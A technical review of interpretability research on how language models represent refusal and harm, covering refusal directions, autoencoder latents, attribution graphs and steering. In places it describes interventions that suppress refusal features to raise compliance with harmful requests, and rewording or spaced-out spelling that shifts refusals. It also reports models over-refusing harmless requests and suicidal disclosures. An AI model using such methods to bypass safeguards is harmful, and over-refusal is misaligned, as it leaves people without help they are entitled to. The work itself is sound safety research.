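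That conclusion may well be right, but the definition establishes only that neither direction affects the other. The dispute about readouts and switches depends more on what affects both, which the definition doesn't cover. Two directions would meet it even if each copied the model's harm value, or if each responded to a different alarming word. Wollschläger and colleagues add that they trained all their directions toward the same target replies, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. They did show that specially optimized text can change the value along one of the independent directions, so the input can affect it, but it is less clear whether ordinary requests do.

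### Different kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. A request may be too vague to answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as though it had a body. Joad and colleagues collected 11 sets of prompts that models may refuse, including several kinds of harmful request and a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed the difference in mean activations between its prompts and benign prompts.

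In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal. Refusals for safety or policy reasons formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing abilities or information formed another.

Two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 without sharing a refusal component, because both are measured from the benign prompts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations on two kinds of refused prompt and $c$ the average on benign prompts, so that the two directions are $a - c$ and $b - c$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at $c$ is 60° and the cosine is 0.5. The two kinds of refused prompt are then no more similar to each other than to the benign prompts. Ten of the 11 sets shared a pool of benign prompts, so this could explain a cosine of 0.5 between them, and evidence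 for a shared component has to come from interventions.

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 92% of the benign ones. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single shared knob for refusal. These results are weaker evidence for that than they first appear, because they come from strong steering, and once a model refuses almost everything, the directions have little room to differ. At lower strengths, the directions for vague or unsupported requests took effect somewhat more gradually. Steering Qwen 7B along the direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception, leaving refusals at about their original rate.

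In a further causal test, removing the safety direction left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in the other cluster intact, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 sets affected every kind of refusal. This supports something between a single mechanism and 11 separate ones.

Steering had a more distinctive effect on how the models refused. The direction for prompts that treat the model as human produced refusals emphasizing that the model isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and directions from harmful requests produced moral judgments or warnings about danger and illegality. These directions therefore carry some information about the reason for refusing, or at least about the wording that usually accompanies it.

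### What the direction is made of

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues decomposed them with sparse autoencoders at the decision position. They scored each latent by how often it was active on prompts the model rightly refused, minus how often it was active on benign prompts it answered. A few of the highest-scoring latents recurred across the 11 sets, while a larger number were specific to one or a few sets, such as latents for legal disclaimers. Combinations of the top latents closely matched the original directions, with average cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. Steering along these latents also produced refusals, whereas steering along random latents had much weaker effects.

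A language model labeled the core latents with phrases such as harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation. If the labels are right, the refusal direction includes concepts of harm even at the decision position, which would favor a readout. But the scoring selects any latent that distinguishes refused prompts from answered ones, so, like the difference in means, it does not separate harm from refusal. Several core latents were labeled as being about harm on one dataset and about the model's abilities on another. A latent that is active both for a request to help with a crime and for one the model cannot carry out seems more likely to represent declining than harm.

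Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma 2 9B declines harmful requests and how it declines to reveal things about itself, such as its system prompt (the hidden instructions from the developer). They trained one linear classifier to separate harmful from ordinary prompts and another to separate questions about the model from ordinary prompts. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine of 0.252. Their cosines with the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts were 0.68 and 0.24, respectively. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the usual refusal direction as a mixture containing both directions.

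The geometry alone only weakly supports that interpretation. The harm classifier and the difference in means are two ways of separating the same prompts, so a cosine of 0.68 may reflect how the methods differ more than what the refusal direction contains. The shared set of ordinary prompts could also account for some of the 0.24. Each classifier had only ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where countless directions separate the prompts perfectly. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge this last problem and base their argument on interventions.

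In one intervention, researchers raised 250 latents associated with harmful prompts to their usual level on such prompts while asking the model 50 ordinary questions. It refused 8, in one case calling learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Raising 250 latents associated with questions about the model led to 7 refusals, but in these the model said that a language model can't have personal experiences. Raising random latents caused no refusals in 150 trials. Removing each group mainly reduced refusals of its own kind, so the two groups have at least partly separate effects.

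The main experiment added the harm direction, which is the difference in means for harmful prompts, to Gemma's activations on questions about itself that it already declined to answer. Gemma still declined, but its rate of words and phrases from a safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for a random direction of the same size. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. The experiment used only ten prompts. The vocabulary also included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase is a shift toward formulaic refusals. Still, the harm direction affects how Gemma words its refusals, not only whether it refuses.

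These 250-latent groups mix harm concepts with other features. Of the 15 latents most associated with harmful prompts at layer 20, only three directly concern harm, and others concern things like biology procedures, programming or the structure of a conversation. At layer 9, the top latents mostly represent step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions. By layer 31, they represent apologies, warnings and calls for help. The latents linked to refusal can therefore represent the topic of a request in an early layer and the wording of an apology in a late one. Khindkar and Povarova tested the latents only in large groups, so the contribution of any individual latent is unknown.

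A single latent did pass a causal test in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), but refusal there means declining to guess at a factual question instead of giving a confident wrong answer. In Qwen3 1.7B, all 147 refusals came on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei leaves open whether the direction for this kind of refusal is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests.

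Kazei trained a linear classifier to separate upcoming refusals from wrong answers in the final layer, then decomposed its direction into latents, including ones for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology, and one for the opening word "As". The opening-word latent was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. Steering along it made a refusal opening the most likely next word on all 30 questions tested, up from none. The apology latent was active on 97% of refusals, but the model's refusals didn't contain apologies, and steering along it never produced one. A latent's activity during refusals therefore did not reliably predict whether it affected the output.

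Even the successful steering mostly controlled how the answer opened. When Kazei pushed wrong answers strongly toward refusal along the classifier's direction, 97% began with refusal words but only 30% were refusals. In the rest, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and answered anyway. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced about the same rate of refusal. The direction seems to act almost entirely through the first word, which isn't surprising because it is in the final layer, one step before the output. Directions in the middle layers could still contain much more than the choice of first word.

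Kazei also compared the classifier's direction with the difference in means between refusals and wrong answers. The two were 63° apart, and the difference in means reflected the questions' topics and references to time more than the classifier's direction did. If the same happens with harmful requests, a refusal direction computed with the standard difference-in-means method could partly reflect topics such as weapons or fraud, even where they play no part in the decision to refuse. Its overlap with the harmfulness direction would then overstate how much refusal depends on harm.

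All of these decompositions are limited by how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Kazei's autoencoder explained half of the variance, perhaps partly because its developers had trained it on the base version of the model, before instruction tuning. Khindkar and Povarova give no comparable figure. The high cosines that Joad and colleagues report measure how well the selected latents match the refusal direction, not how much of the whole activation the autoencoder captures. The missing part could matter for refusal in particular. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3 the refusal direction is among the tenth of directions along which activations vary least. Autoencoders learn to account for large variations first, so they could miss a direction like this with little increase in reconstruction error.

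### What an angle cannot show

A network can compute refusal entirely from harm and still write the result along a direction at a right angle to the harm direction, as network A did in the toy example. Two directions can also have the same effect when the angle between them is large. Kazei's opening-word latent and classifier direction were 81° apart in one comparison, but steering along either led to the same refusal openings.

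The decision position makes cosines harder still to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations there effectively use, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis of the activations. If the variance is spread equally over $n$ axes, the ratio is $n$, and if it all lies on one axis, the ratio is 1. At the decision position it was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At tokens within the text of a prompt, it was above 40 in OLMo-3, above 33 in Qwen and above 35 in Llama. The narrowness makes some sense, because every prompt has the same template token at the decision position and the model has little left to do there except begin its reply.

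Unrelated directions overlap a good deal by chance in a space this narrow. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to measure how much of the refusal direction lies within a three-dimensional subspace of moral content. To check the method, he first measured how much of each known moral direction lies within the span of the others. At OLMo-3's decision position, the moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions with the same spread as the activations reached 0.557. The expected score for a random direction in about 15 dimensions is $\sqrt{3/14.7}$, or 0.45, so the moral directions did no better than chance. A low score for refusal at this position therefore can't show that it lacks moral content, and Reblitz-Richardson rejects such tests wherever the participation ratio is below 30.

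He does accept cosines between two directions that both come from the decision position, as long as they are compared with the right chance level. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgments had a cosine of 0.10, and the threshold for chance was 0.41. He interprets this as active separation, which seems too strong, because roughly three in ten pairs of random directions in a 15-dimensional space have a cosine within 0.10 of zero. The result is good evidence against a large overlap, but it doesn't suggest that anything has pushed the two directions apart.

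The harmfulness direction comes from the request, where activations vary along many more dimensions than at the decision position, and most of that variation has no counterpart there. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the architecture itself also tends to make a model's representations of the content orthogonal to those of its decision. The low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 is therefore roughly to be expected whether or not harm drives refusal.

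GPT-OSS-20B illustrates how much the answer can depend on where and how one measures. Reblitz-Richardson reports three cosines between harm and refusal in this one model:

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Both directions at the end of the request | 0.977 |
| Both within the reasoning the model writes before it answers | 0.49 |
| Harm at the end of the request, refusal further downstream | 0.16 |

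The highest figure is weak evidence that refusal and harm are the same thing, because at the end of the request the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts and were bound to be nearly identical. The lowest figure, which would suggest they are almost unrelated, is also hard to interpret because it compares different positions. The contrasts overlap less within the reasoning, so the 0.49 measured there is the most informative of the three. That figure depends on first rescaling each dimension of the activations to the same variance, and without rescaling it is 0.57. A moderate similarity could mean that the model's representation of harm influences the refusal decision, or that the refusal direction still carries some information about the topic of harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the link in GPT-OSS as correlational, and bases his causal claim about harm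 on patching experiments in OLMo-3.

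## Tracing the features that drive refusal

The model's reply is nearly determined by the decision position. Joad and colleagues note that their analysis, which uses only latents from that position, captures the model's commitment to respond and not the input features that led to it. To learn what sets the refusal direction's value, researchers have to work backward to earlier layers and the words of the request. Finding that the value depends on concepts such as fraud or disease would favor a readout of harm, especially if the model still refuses when the same concepts are worded differently. If the value instead depends on individual words or the request's format, that would favor a separate behavioral switch.

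### Working backward with gradients

Lee, Breck and Arditi traced refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They started from a single number, the value of the refusal direction at layer 15 on the last template token:

$$R = x^{(15)}_{\text{last}} \cdot r$$

They then computed the gradient of this number with respect to the activations at layer 5. A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Here it is a vector at each token $t$ of the prompt,

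$$g_t = \nabla_{x^{(5)}_t} R$$

which points in the direction that would raise $R$ fastest.

This vector has no obvious meaning by itself, so they compared it with the latents of a sparse autoencoder for layer 5. Each latent's score is the dot product of its direction $d_i$ with the gradient, summed over the tokens of the prompt:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot g_t$$

A high positive score means that making the latent slightly more active would push the model toward refusing, and a negative score means it would push the model away from refusing. One backward pass scores every latent, whereas steering along each one would take thousands of runs. Lee, Breck and Arditi therefore used the scores to choose candidates and tested only the top few by steering.

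The score ignores whether a latent is active on the prompt. Standard attribution takes this into account by multiplying by the latent's activation strength:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \sum_t z_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that the gradient finds latents that could cause an output, while attribution estimates which ones did cause it.

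This matters in the version of the earlier toy network where either cue is enough for refusal ($a = b = 1$). For the question about killing the lights, the harm value is 0 and the alarming-word value is 1, and the network refuses. The gradient of $r$ is 1 for both cues, so a gradient score ranks them equally. Weighting the gradient by activation gives harm a score of 0 and the alarming word a score of 1, which correctly identifies the word as the cause of the refusal.

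Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared attribution with the simpler method of ranking latents by how much their activity differs between two models. In two kinds of misbehavior unrelated to refusal, the top 100 latents selected by attribution included more that changed the behavior when steered. Kazei's apology latent showed that activity alone can be misleading for refusal too.

Gemma complied with all the requests that Lee, Breck and Arditi analyzed. Because there was no refusal to attribute, the gradient was the natural choice. Their results describe what the refusal computation is sensitive to, but don't identify the cause of any refusal in ordinary use.

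### Hugs, bacteria and payments

They wrote three harmless requests that could sound suspicious, and found these latents among the highest scores:

| Request | Latents that push toward refusal |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging someone | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| How to run a lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| How to get a client to pay for a service | Scams, hiding, fakes |

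To test the latents, Lee, Breck and Arditi added each one's direction at layer 5, only on the prompt tokens and usually scaled to the latent's highest recorded activation. In all three cases, steering made Gemma refuse and mention the matching concern. With the infectious-disease latent, for example, Gemma objected to creating a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

For the hugging request, they also plotted $R$ against steering strength. The top latents raised $R$ most at strengths of about 10 to 30, close to their usual maximum, and randomly chosen latents had a smaller effect. The latents with the most negative scores concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures, so the scores seem to rank latents by whether they suggest a harmful or an innocent reading of the request.

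This favors a readout, since refusal responds to concepts that fit each request. But a latent for scams might represent the word "scam", the topic of scams or the judgment that the user wants to run one. In the toy network, it could belong to either the harm axis or the alarming-word axis, and steering along it would produce a refusal either way. A question about how to recognize a scam would presumably activate the same latent. Lee, Breck and Arditi did not test whether Gemma refuses less when a request about a dangerous topic has an innocent purpose.

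The wording of the refusals is weaker evidence than it looks. Steering adds a representation of infectious disease to the prompt's activations, and later tokens can pick it up through attention. Gemma could therefore mention a pathogen whether or not that concept caused the refusal. In discussing the study, the researchers agreed that models often justify refusals after the fact, but they found it interesting that the reasons matched the latents they had added.

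When Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction to Gemma 2 9B and asked it to reveal its safety guidelines, it wrote that it would not assist in illegal or harmful activities, although the request was still harmless. This shows that the model's stated reason for refusing can easily change while its decision stays the same.

Another of their results suggests that the latents that can trigger a refusal may differ from those that sustain one. They suppressed the 250 latents most associated with harmful prompts at three depths. At layer 9, this barely changed how much Gemma complied with harmful requests (by 0.05 on a five-point scale), while at layer 20 it raised compliance by 0.85. Lee, Breck and Arditi caused refusals by adding a single latent even earlier, at layer 5 of the smaller Gemma. These results could both hold even within one model. If many early features indicate that a request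 is harmful, adding one can be enough to cause a refusal, while removing some leaves others that can still cause it.

### Why the requests had to be borderline

Lee, Breck and Arditi wrote their prompts to be close to the border between refusal and compliance, and they describe the three examples as "very cherry-picked". They expect the method to be sensitive to phrasing and think it doesn't yield very interpretable latents for requests far from the border.

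When refusal has a threshold, its gradient with respect to harm can be 0 even if harm controls refusal. In network A, refusal $r$ depends only on harm $h$, with $r = \max(0, h - 0.5)$. On an ordinary harmless request, $h$ is 0, and raising it to 0.1 leaves $r$ at 0. The gradient is therefore 0, and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that harm has no influence.

Real networks probably have smoother thresholds. Suppose the sharp corner becomes a gentle curve, so that the gradient is

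$$\frac{dr}{dh} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(h - 0.5)}}$$

This is about 0.007 for an ordinary harmless request, 0.27 at $h = 0.4$, and 0.5 at the threshold. Far below the threshold, the effect of harm is so small that unrelated features could easily hide it, but near the threshold it is dozens of times larger.

Gradients can also mislead on requests that a model firmly refuses. If the refusal value levels off at a high level, small changes in harm no longer affect it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out this problem for attribution in general and mention integrated gradients as one remedy, which averages the gradient along a path between two states instead of measuring it at one point. In the original network A, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path from $h = 0$ to $h = 1$ and 1 for the second half. The average is 0.5, which equals the rise in $r$.

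### Separating harm latents from refusal latents

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses integrated gradients to study whether latents for harm activate separate latents for refusal when Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse a request.

The researchers kept the ten latents in each layer whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each contributed to the model starting its reply with "I", as in "I cannot help", and selected the 20 that contributed most. The opening word is a rough proxy for a whole refusal. When they skipped the similarity step, attribution in Gemma tended to pick out latents for things like creativity and programming syntax.

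To separate refusal latents from harm latents, they repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request that both models refused more than 80% of the time, including fraud, physical harm and economic harm. They classified the latents selected in all seven categories as refusal latents, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, and the remaining latents in each category as that category's harm latents.

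Yeo and colleagues then suppressed either the harm latents or the refusal latents while holding the other group at its normal values. Suppressing the refusal latents disrupted refusal much more than suppressing the harm latents, even when the harm latents came from the same category as the request. In Llama, suppressing the harm latents alone had little effect. This makes sense if the harm latents act through the refusal latents, because holding the refusal latents fixed would block that effect.

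In the more direct test, they suppressed the harm latents and measured how the refusal latents responded on the closing template tokens, where the refusal latents are most active. For comparison, they suppressed random sets containing 100 times as many latents.

| Effect | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal-latent activity, harm latents suppressed | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fall in refusal-latent activity, random latents suppressed | 0.05 | 0.19 |
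| Drop in probability of "I", harm latents suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in probability of "I", random latents suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

About half of the refusal latents' activity depended on the harm latents. Yeo and colleagues conclude that models encode harm and refusal as distinct features, with the harm features influencing the refusal features. If so, refusal and harm have separate directions, but harm still drives refusal, as the readout view predicts.

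This conclusion is less certain because the labels "harm" and "refusal" depend on whether a latent recurs across categories. A latent meaning "this request is harmful" should recur in all seven, so the sorting would count the model's most general concept of harm as part of refusal. The effect of the "harm" latents on the "refusal" latents might then be an effect of specific harm concepts on a general one, at a stage before refusal.

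The other problem is that the latents were selected for their similarity to the refusal direction. The harm latents had an average cosine of 0.19 with it, not much below the refusal latents' 0.23. Suppressing a latent that points partly along the refusal direction directly lowers the value along that direction, whatever the latent represents. This would also make later latents with similar directions less active. Random latents mostly lack this alignment, so comparing against them doesn't rule out this effect. A better control would use latents that are just as similar to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

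The same step could exclude the features that matter most. In network A, the harm axis is at right angles to the refusal axis, so a search for latents similar to the refusal direction would miss it. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their preselection may be suboptimal and that their small sets may omit relevant latents.

They also took harmful requests that the models answered because the wording made them look innocent, and compared them with plain versions of the same requests that the models refused. On the innocent-looking versions, Gemma's refusal latents were 73% less active and its harm latents 49% less active. Llama's refusal latents were 40% less active and its harm latents only 10% less active. Much of Gemma's failure to refuse may therefore come from a failure to detect the harm. In Llama, something other than these harm latents seems to have lowered the refusal signal.

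But the harm latents may be responding to particular words rather than to harm itself. Yeo and colleagues observe that latents often respond to specific tokens (one for risky behavior activates on "overdosing") and that innocent-looking wording tends to replace harmful verbs. A latent that stops activating when the verb changes is closer to the alarming-word axis than to the harm axis. Gemma's results could then mean that refusal depended on the verb.

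Some later work builds on the division between harm and refusal. *REINS* (2026), a method for making models refuse more reliably, suppresses features that support harmful continuations and strengthens features that are active while the model writes refusals. It chooses the features to suppress separately for each prompt, using gradient times activation. This design makes sense if harm and refusal use different features, but the features it calls harmful support an answer the model might write, so they don't necessarily represent a judgment about the request.

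### A general feature for harmful requests

In 2025, Anthropic traced refusals in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reproduces what the model's MLP layers compute instead of just describing an activation. They then built attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and estimate how much each contributed to the others and to the next word. Claude usually begins a refusal with "I", so they traced back from that word to the features that contributed to it.

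One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone, but it refuses this request because mixing the two produces a toxic gas. The request contains no violent word and has an ordinary commercial purpose, so Claude has to infer the danger. A switch triggered by alarming words should fail to trigger here. The main uncertainty is whether Claude has learned to treat the pair of words as a cue, since warnings against this mixture are common. A newly discovered dangerous mixture would be a better test.

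Anthropic's researchers also examined which connections between features hold across prompts. They found that features for specific harms fed into a general "harmful request" feature, which in turn fed into features for refusing. The features for specific harms were active mostly in ordinary text outside assistant conversations, such as discussions of backdoors in hacking. The general feature was active on many kinds of harmful request, but mainly in conversations.

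To check this more widely, the researchers built graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusals. These features were strongly interconnected but fell loosely into several groups. The researchers suggest that the refusal mechanism is more complicated than a single linear classifier, which fits the finding that refusal directions can form cones.

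When the researchers trained feature dictionaries only on pretraining data, they found very few refusal features. From this and the pattern of connections between features, they hypothesize that models learn about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines these into a general feature for harmful requests, which triggers refusal. Their evidence shows which texts activate the features in a finished model, but they did not observe the features forming.

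If the hypothesis is right, the general feature has its own weights and formed later in training, but its value still depends on knowledge the model gained earlier. Like the readout in the earlier example, it is separate from harm in most ways but still controlled by it. A new fact about a poison might then affect refusal through the existing connections, but only if learning the fact activated one of the specific harm features strongly connected to the general one.

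Claude's refusals also depended on more than the presence of a dangerous topic. In the graph for a direct request for bomb-making instructions, features for "bomb" combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activated features for harmful requests. In a conversation where Claude had failed to refuse, strongly activating a feature for making a bomb caused an immediate refusal, but activating features for the word "bomb" in general contexts raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%, at any strength tested. Here refusal seems to depend on what the user wants to do, not just on the word "bomb".

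Anthropic found that a different mechanism produces refusals when questions involve unfamiliar names. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and recognizing the name suppresses them.

### When the graph runs out

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) complicates this account with a request for bomb-making instructions that spelled "bomb" as separate letters. The researchers had expected the case to be routine. Claude refused, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. The features for "bomb" connected directly to the features for harmful requests.

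To test whether the word "make" affected the reply, the researchers replaced it with "detect". Claude refused the now harmless request, writing that it doesn't give advice on creating explosives. It also refused a plain question about detecting a bomb when "bomb" was spelled out in the same way. When the word was spelled normally, Claude answered with sensible safety advice.

The feature for "bomb" can't explain this by itself, because it was more active on the normally spelled question that Claude answered. The researchers tried to trace the harmful-request features back further but mostly reached error nodes, which stand for parts of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They speculate that the spaced-out letters resemble tricks that the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would confirm this.

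This is some of the best evidence that a cue other than harm can trigger refusal. Changing the spelling changed whether Claude refused, though the request's purpose stayed harmless. But the harmful-request features were active, so Claude may have misjudged the request because of its spelling and then refused as usual, which would fit a readout of a mistaken harm concept. The result would fully support a separate switch if Claude had represented the request as harmless.

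The researchers also traced the word "creating" in the refusal of the harmless question to the concept of a bomb and to features for naming something harmful that the model would refuse to help with. Once the reply had begun with words that announce a refusal, the sentence grammatically had to name something to refuse, and creating explosives fit. Suppressing the refusal features at this point changed the continuation to "bomb detection", which described the actual request. The reason given for this refusal therefore depended partly on how the sentence had begun.

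They also found problems with their feature labels. One feature seemed specific to bomb-making in the public examples, but those came from too narrow a set of texts. The feature was also active on usernames and program code containing "bomb", and a request for a meme about the bomb emoji activated it more than a request to make a real bomb. One harmful-request feature was almost as active on a question about the contents of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book with instructions for making explosives, as on a short question about making a bomb (78.2% and 78.8% of the reference value). A question about the book's contents is not a request for help with an attack, so this feature may detect less than its label implies.

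### Finding the parts without finding the concepts

Several studies in 2026 traced refusal to parts of the network more precisely, but revealed less about what those parts mean. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) studied connections between components in Qwen2.5 7B. After an intervention had removed the refusal direction's value, a connected set of 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections before layer 15 was enough to restore about 99% of it.

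In a related test, they disrupted a larger set of 3,000 connections, which made a refusal much less likely. Restoring only the value of the refusal direction at layer 15 recovered 94% of the loss, so in this model nearly everything those connections contributed to refusal passed through that one value. This supports Lee, Breck and Arditi's decision to trace it.

The 699 connections show which attention and MLP components can rebuild the refusal signal, but not whether those components carry a judgment of harm, a dangerous topic or a suspicious word. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also caution that their circuit restores a signal they had removed, and that the model may build this signal differently when it processes an ordinary request. Similarly, they note that the pathway that carries the effect of steering may not be the one that normally produces the behavior. The same limitation could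 apply to the latents that Lee, Breck and Arditi used to cause refusals.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* finds that attention components make the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction in all four models it studies. In Mistral-3.2-Small and Qwen3 4B, one early attention component contributes more than many components closer to the layer where the direction was measured, despite being seven to ten layers further back. This is consistent with refusal depending on the request's content from early on, but it doesn't show which content.

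*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studies messages in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. These people are usually seeking support, and a refusal can harm them. The paper computes refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding anything related to suicide or self-harm. The value along the direction still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse. It scored 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the dataset, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interventions confirmed that the direction contributed to the refusals.

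A refusal signal for harmful requests also responds to some messages in which the user isn't asking for harmful help. The models may be reacting to the topic of self-harm, or they may be misclassifying the messages as harmful requests. Goel and colleagues note that their results don't establish the second explanation.

They also built attribution graphs for 20 poor responses from three small models. In Gemma 2 2B, concepts related to distress fed a group of features for hedging and negation. In Llama 3.2 1B, cues about suicide activated concepts of depression, which led to an apology and the formatting of an online forum. Qwen2.5 1.5B activated concepts for crisis resources, but a separate template for supportive letters shaped the reply. These graphs are exploratory, and most of their features concern the style of the response. They suggest that similar cues can lead to quite different replies,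 depending on what else the cues activate.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that a direction for a compliant persona can stop the refusal signal from reaching the reply in later layers. Even a complete list of upstream concepts therefore wouldn't fully predict refusals.

### Missing features and unreliable labels

Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders from base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. These autoencoders may lack a latent for refusing, since Anthropic found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. Without such a latent, an autoencoder can only represent refusal through other latents. Yeo and colleagues associate their refusal latents with ideas such as compliance, approval and caution, which might be the nearest available substitutes.

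Gemma's autoencoders were trained on the base model, so researchers tested whether this mattered by training them further on chat data. The cosine between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 (an angle of about 31°) to 0.98 (about 11°). The original autoencoder therefore captured most of the direction, but the part it missed could include features that fine-tuning created.

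Yeo and colleagues warn that machine-written labels for latents can be spurious, and required evidence of a causal effect before interpreting a latent. This requirement excludes latents that have no effect, but those that remain can still be mislabeled. For example, suppressing a latent labeled "violence" may reduce refusals even if the latent actually responds to exclamation marks.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier circuit tracing relied on people interpreting features case by case. Its automated system describes features by what activates them and what they affect, then groups similar ones and scores the descriptions. Including effects should help in studying refusal, because a feature that represents harm and one that triggers refusal may be active on the same requests but influence different outputs. A description that fits familiar harmful requests could still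 fail on requests written with spaced-out letters or about a newly discovered poison, so the range of test prompts still matters.

### The refusal activity that remains

In the experiments by Yeo and colleagues, about half of the refusal latents' activity remained, even though the intervention did more than switch off the harm latents. One explanation is that they suppressed only a small part of the model's information about harm. They used at most 13 harm latents per category in Gemma and 10 in Llama, all chosen for their similarity to the refusal direction. Other latents, or the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not capture, could have carried the rest. Another explanation is that refusal also responds to cues unrelated to harm.

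The toy network shows that a fall of half can't distinguish these explanations. In network A, only harm controls refusal, and a typical harmful request gives $h = 1$ and $r = 0.5$. If an experimenter finds and removes only a quarter of the harm value, $h$ falls to 0.75 and $r$ falls by half, to 0.25.

A network with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ gives $r = 1$ on the same request. Completely removing the harm value lowers $r$ to 0.5, again by half, but this network still refuses because the alarming word is enough without harm. Harm alone can raise $r$ to the threshold but not above it. The network therefore refuses exactly the same requests as network B, where harm has no influence.

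The drop in the probability of a refusal opening helps separate these cases. Suppressing the harm latents lowered it by 0.71 in Gemma, so the model often began its reply differently, which wouldn't happen if an alarming word were always enough to trigger refusal. The drop was 0.37 in Llama, where other cues may matter more. A more decisive experiment would suppress progressively larger sets of harm latents, matched with control latents equally similar to the refusal direction. If refusal depends only on harm, the refusal signal should fall toward its level for harmless requests as the sets become more complete. If it levels off well above that, other cues must be contributing.

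## Whether steering refusal changes the model's judgement of harm

If the refusal direction carries the belief that a request is harmful, adding it to the model's activations on a harmless request should make the model refuse and also answer yes when asked whether the request could cause harm. If the direction only produces refusals, the model should refuse but still answer no.

Steering refusal and measuring the model's judgement of harm tests what the refusal direction represents, but it doesn't show whether the direction is a readout or a switch. In network A of the toy example, refusal depends only on harm, yet raising the refusal value leaves the harm value unchanged because no connection runs from refusal back to harm. Both views therefore predict that steering refusal won't change the model's judgement of harm. Raising the harm value would distinguish them, because it should cause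 refusals if refusal is a readout and have no effect on refusal if other cues set it.

### Two ways to induce refusal

Zhao and colleagues tried both interventions on harmless requests that three chat models normally answer. In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction at its most effective layer (layer 9) made the model refuse 94% of the requests, and adding the refusal direction at its most effective layer (layer 11) made it refuse all of them. In Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, even at its most effective layer.

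The Llama 3 result is what we would expect if refusal reads out harm. For the other two models, Zhao and colleagues speculate that refusal uses the harm signal but that the signal alone is sometimes not enough to trigger it. The toy network with $a = b = 0.5$ behaves this way, since it refuses a harmful request only when the request also contains an alarming word. The vectors' sizes could also explain the difference. The experiment added each direction at its original length, so adding the harmfulness direction may have changed the activations less.

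The high rate in Llama 3 could also arise because the harmfulness direction includes early traces of refusal, which would cause refusals directly. The model had refused most of the harmful requests used to compute the direction. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to different replies.

### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which they state what a user wants and then ask the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, a model that represents a request as harmful starts its reply with a refusal. In this task, the same representation should lead to "Certainly", a word that usually opens a helpful reply.

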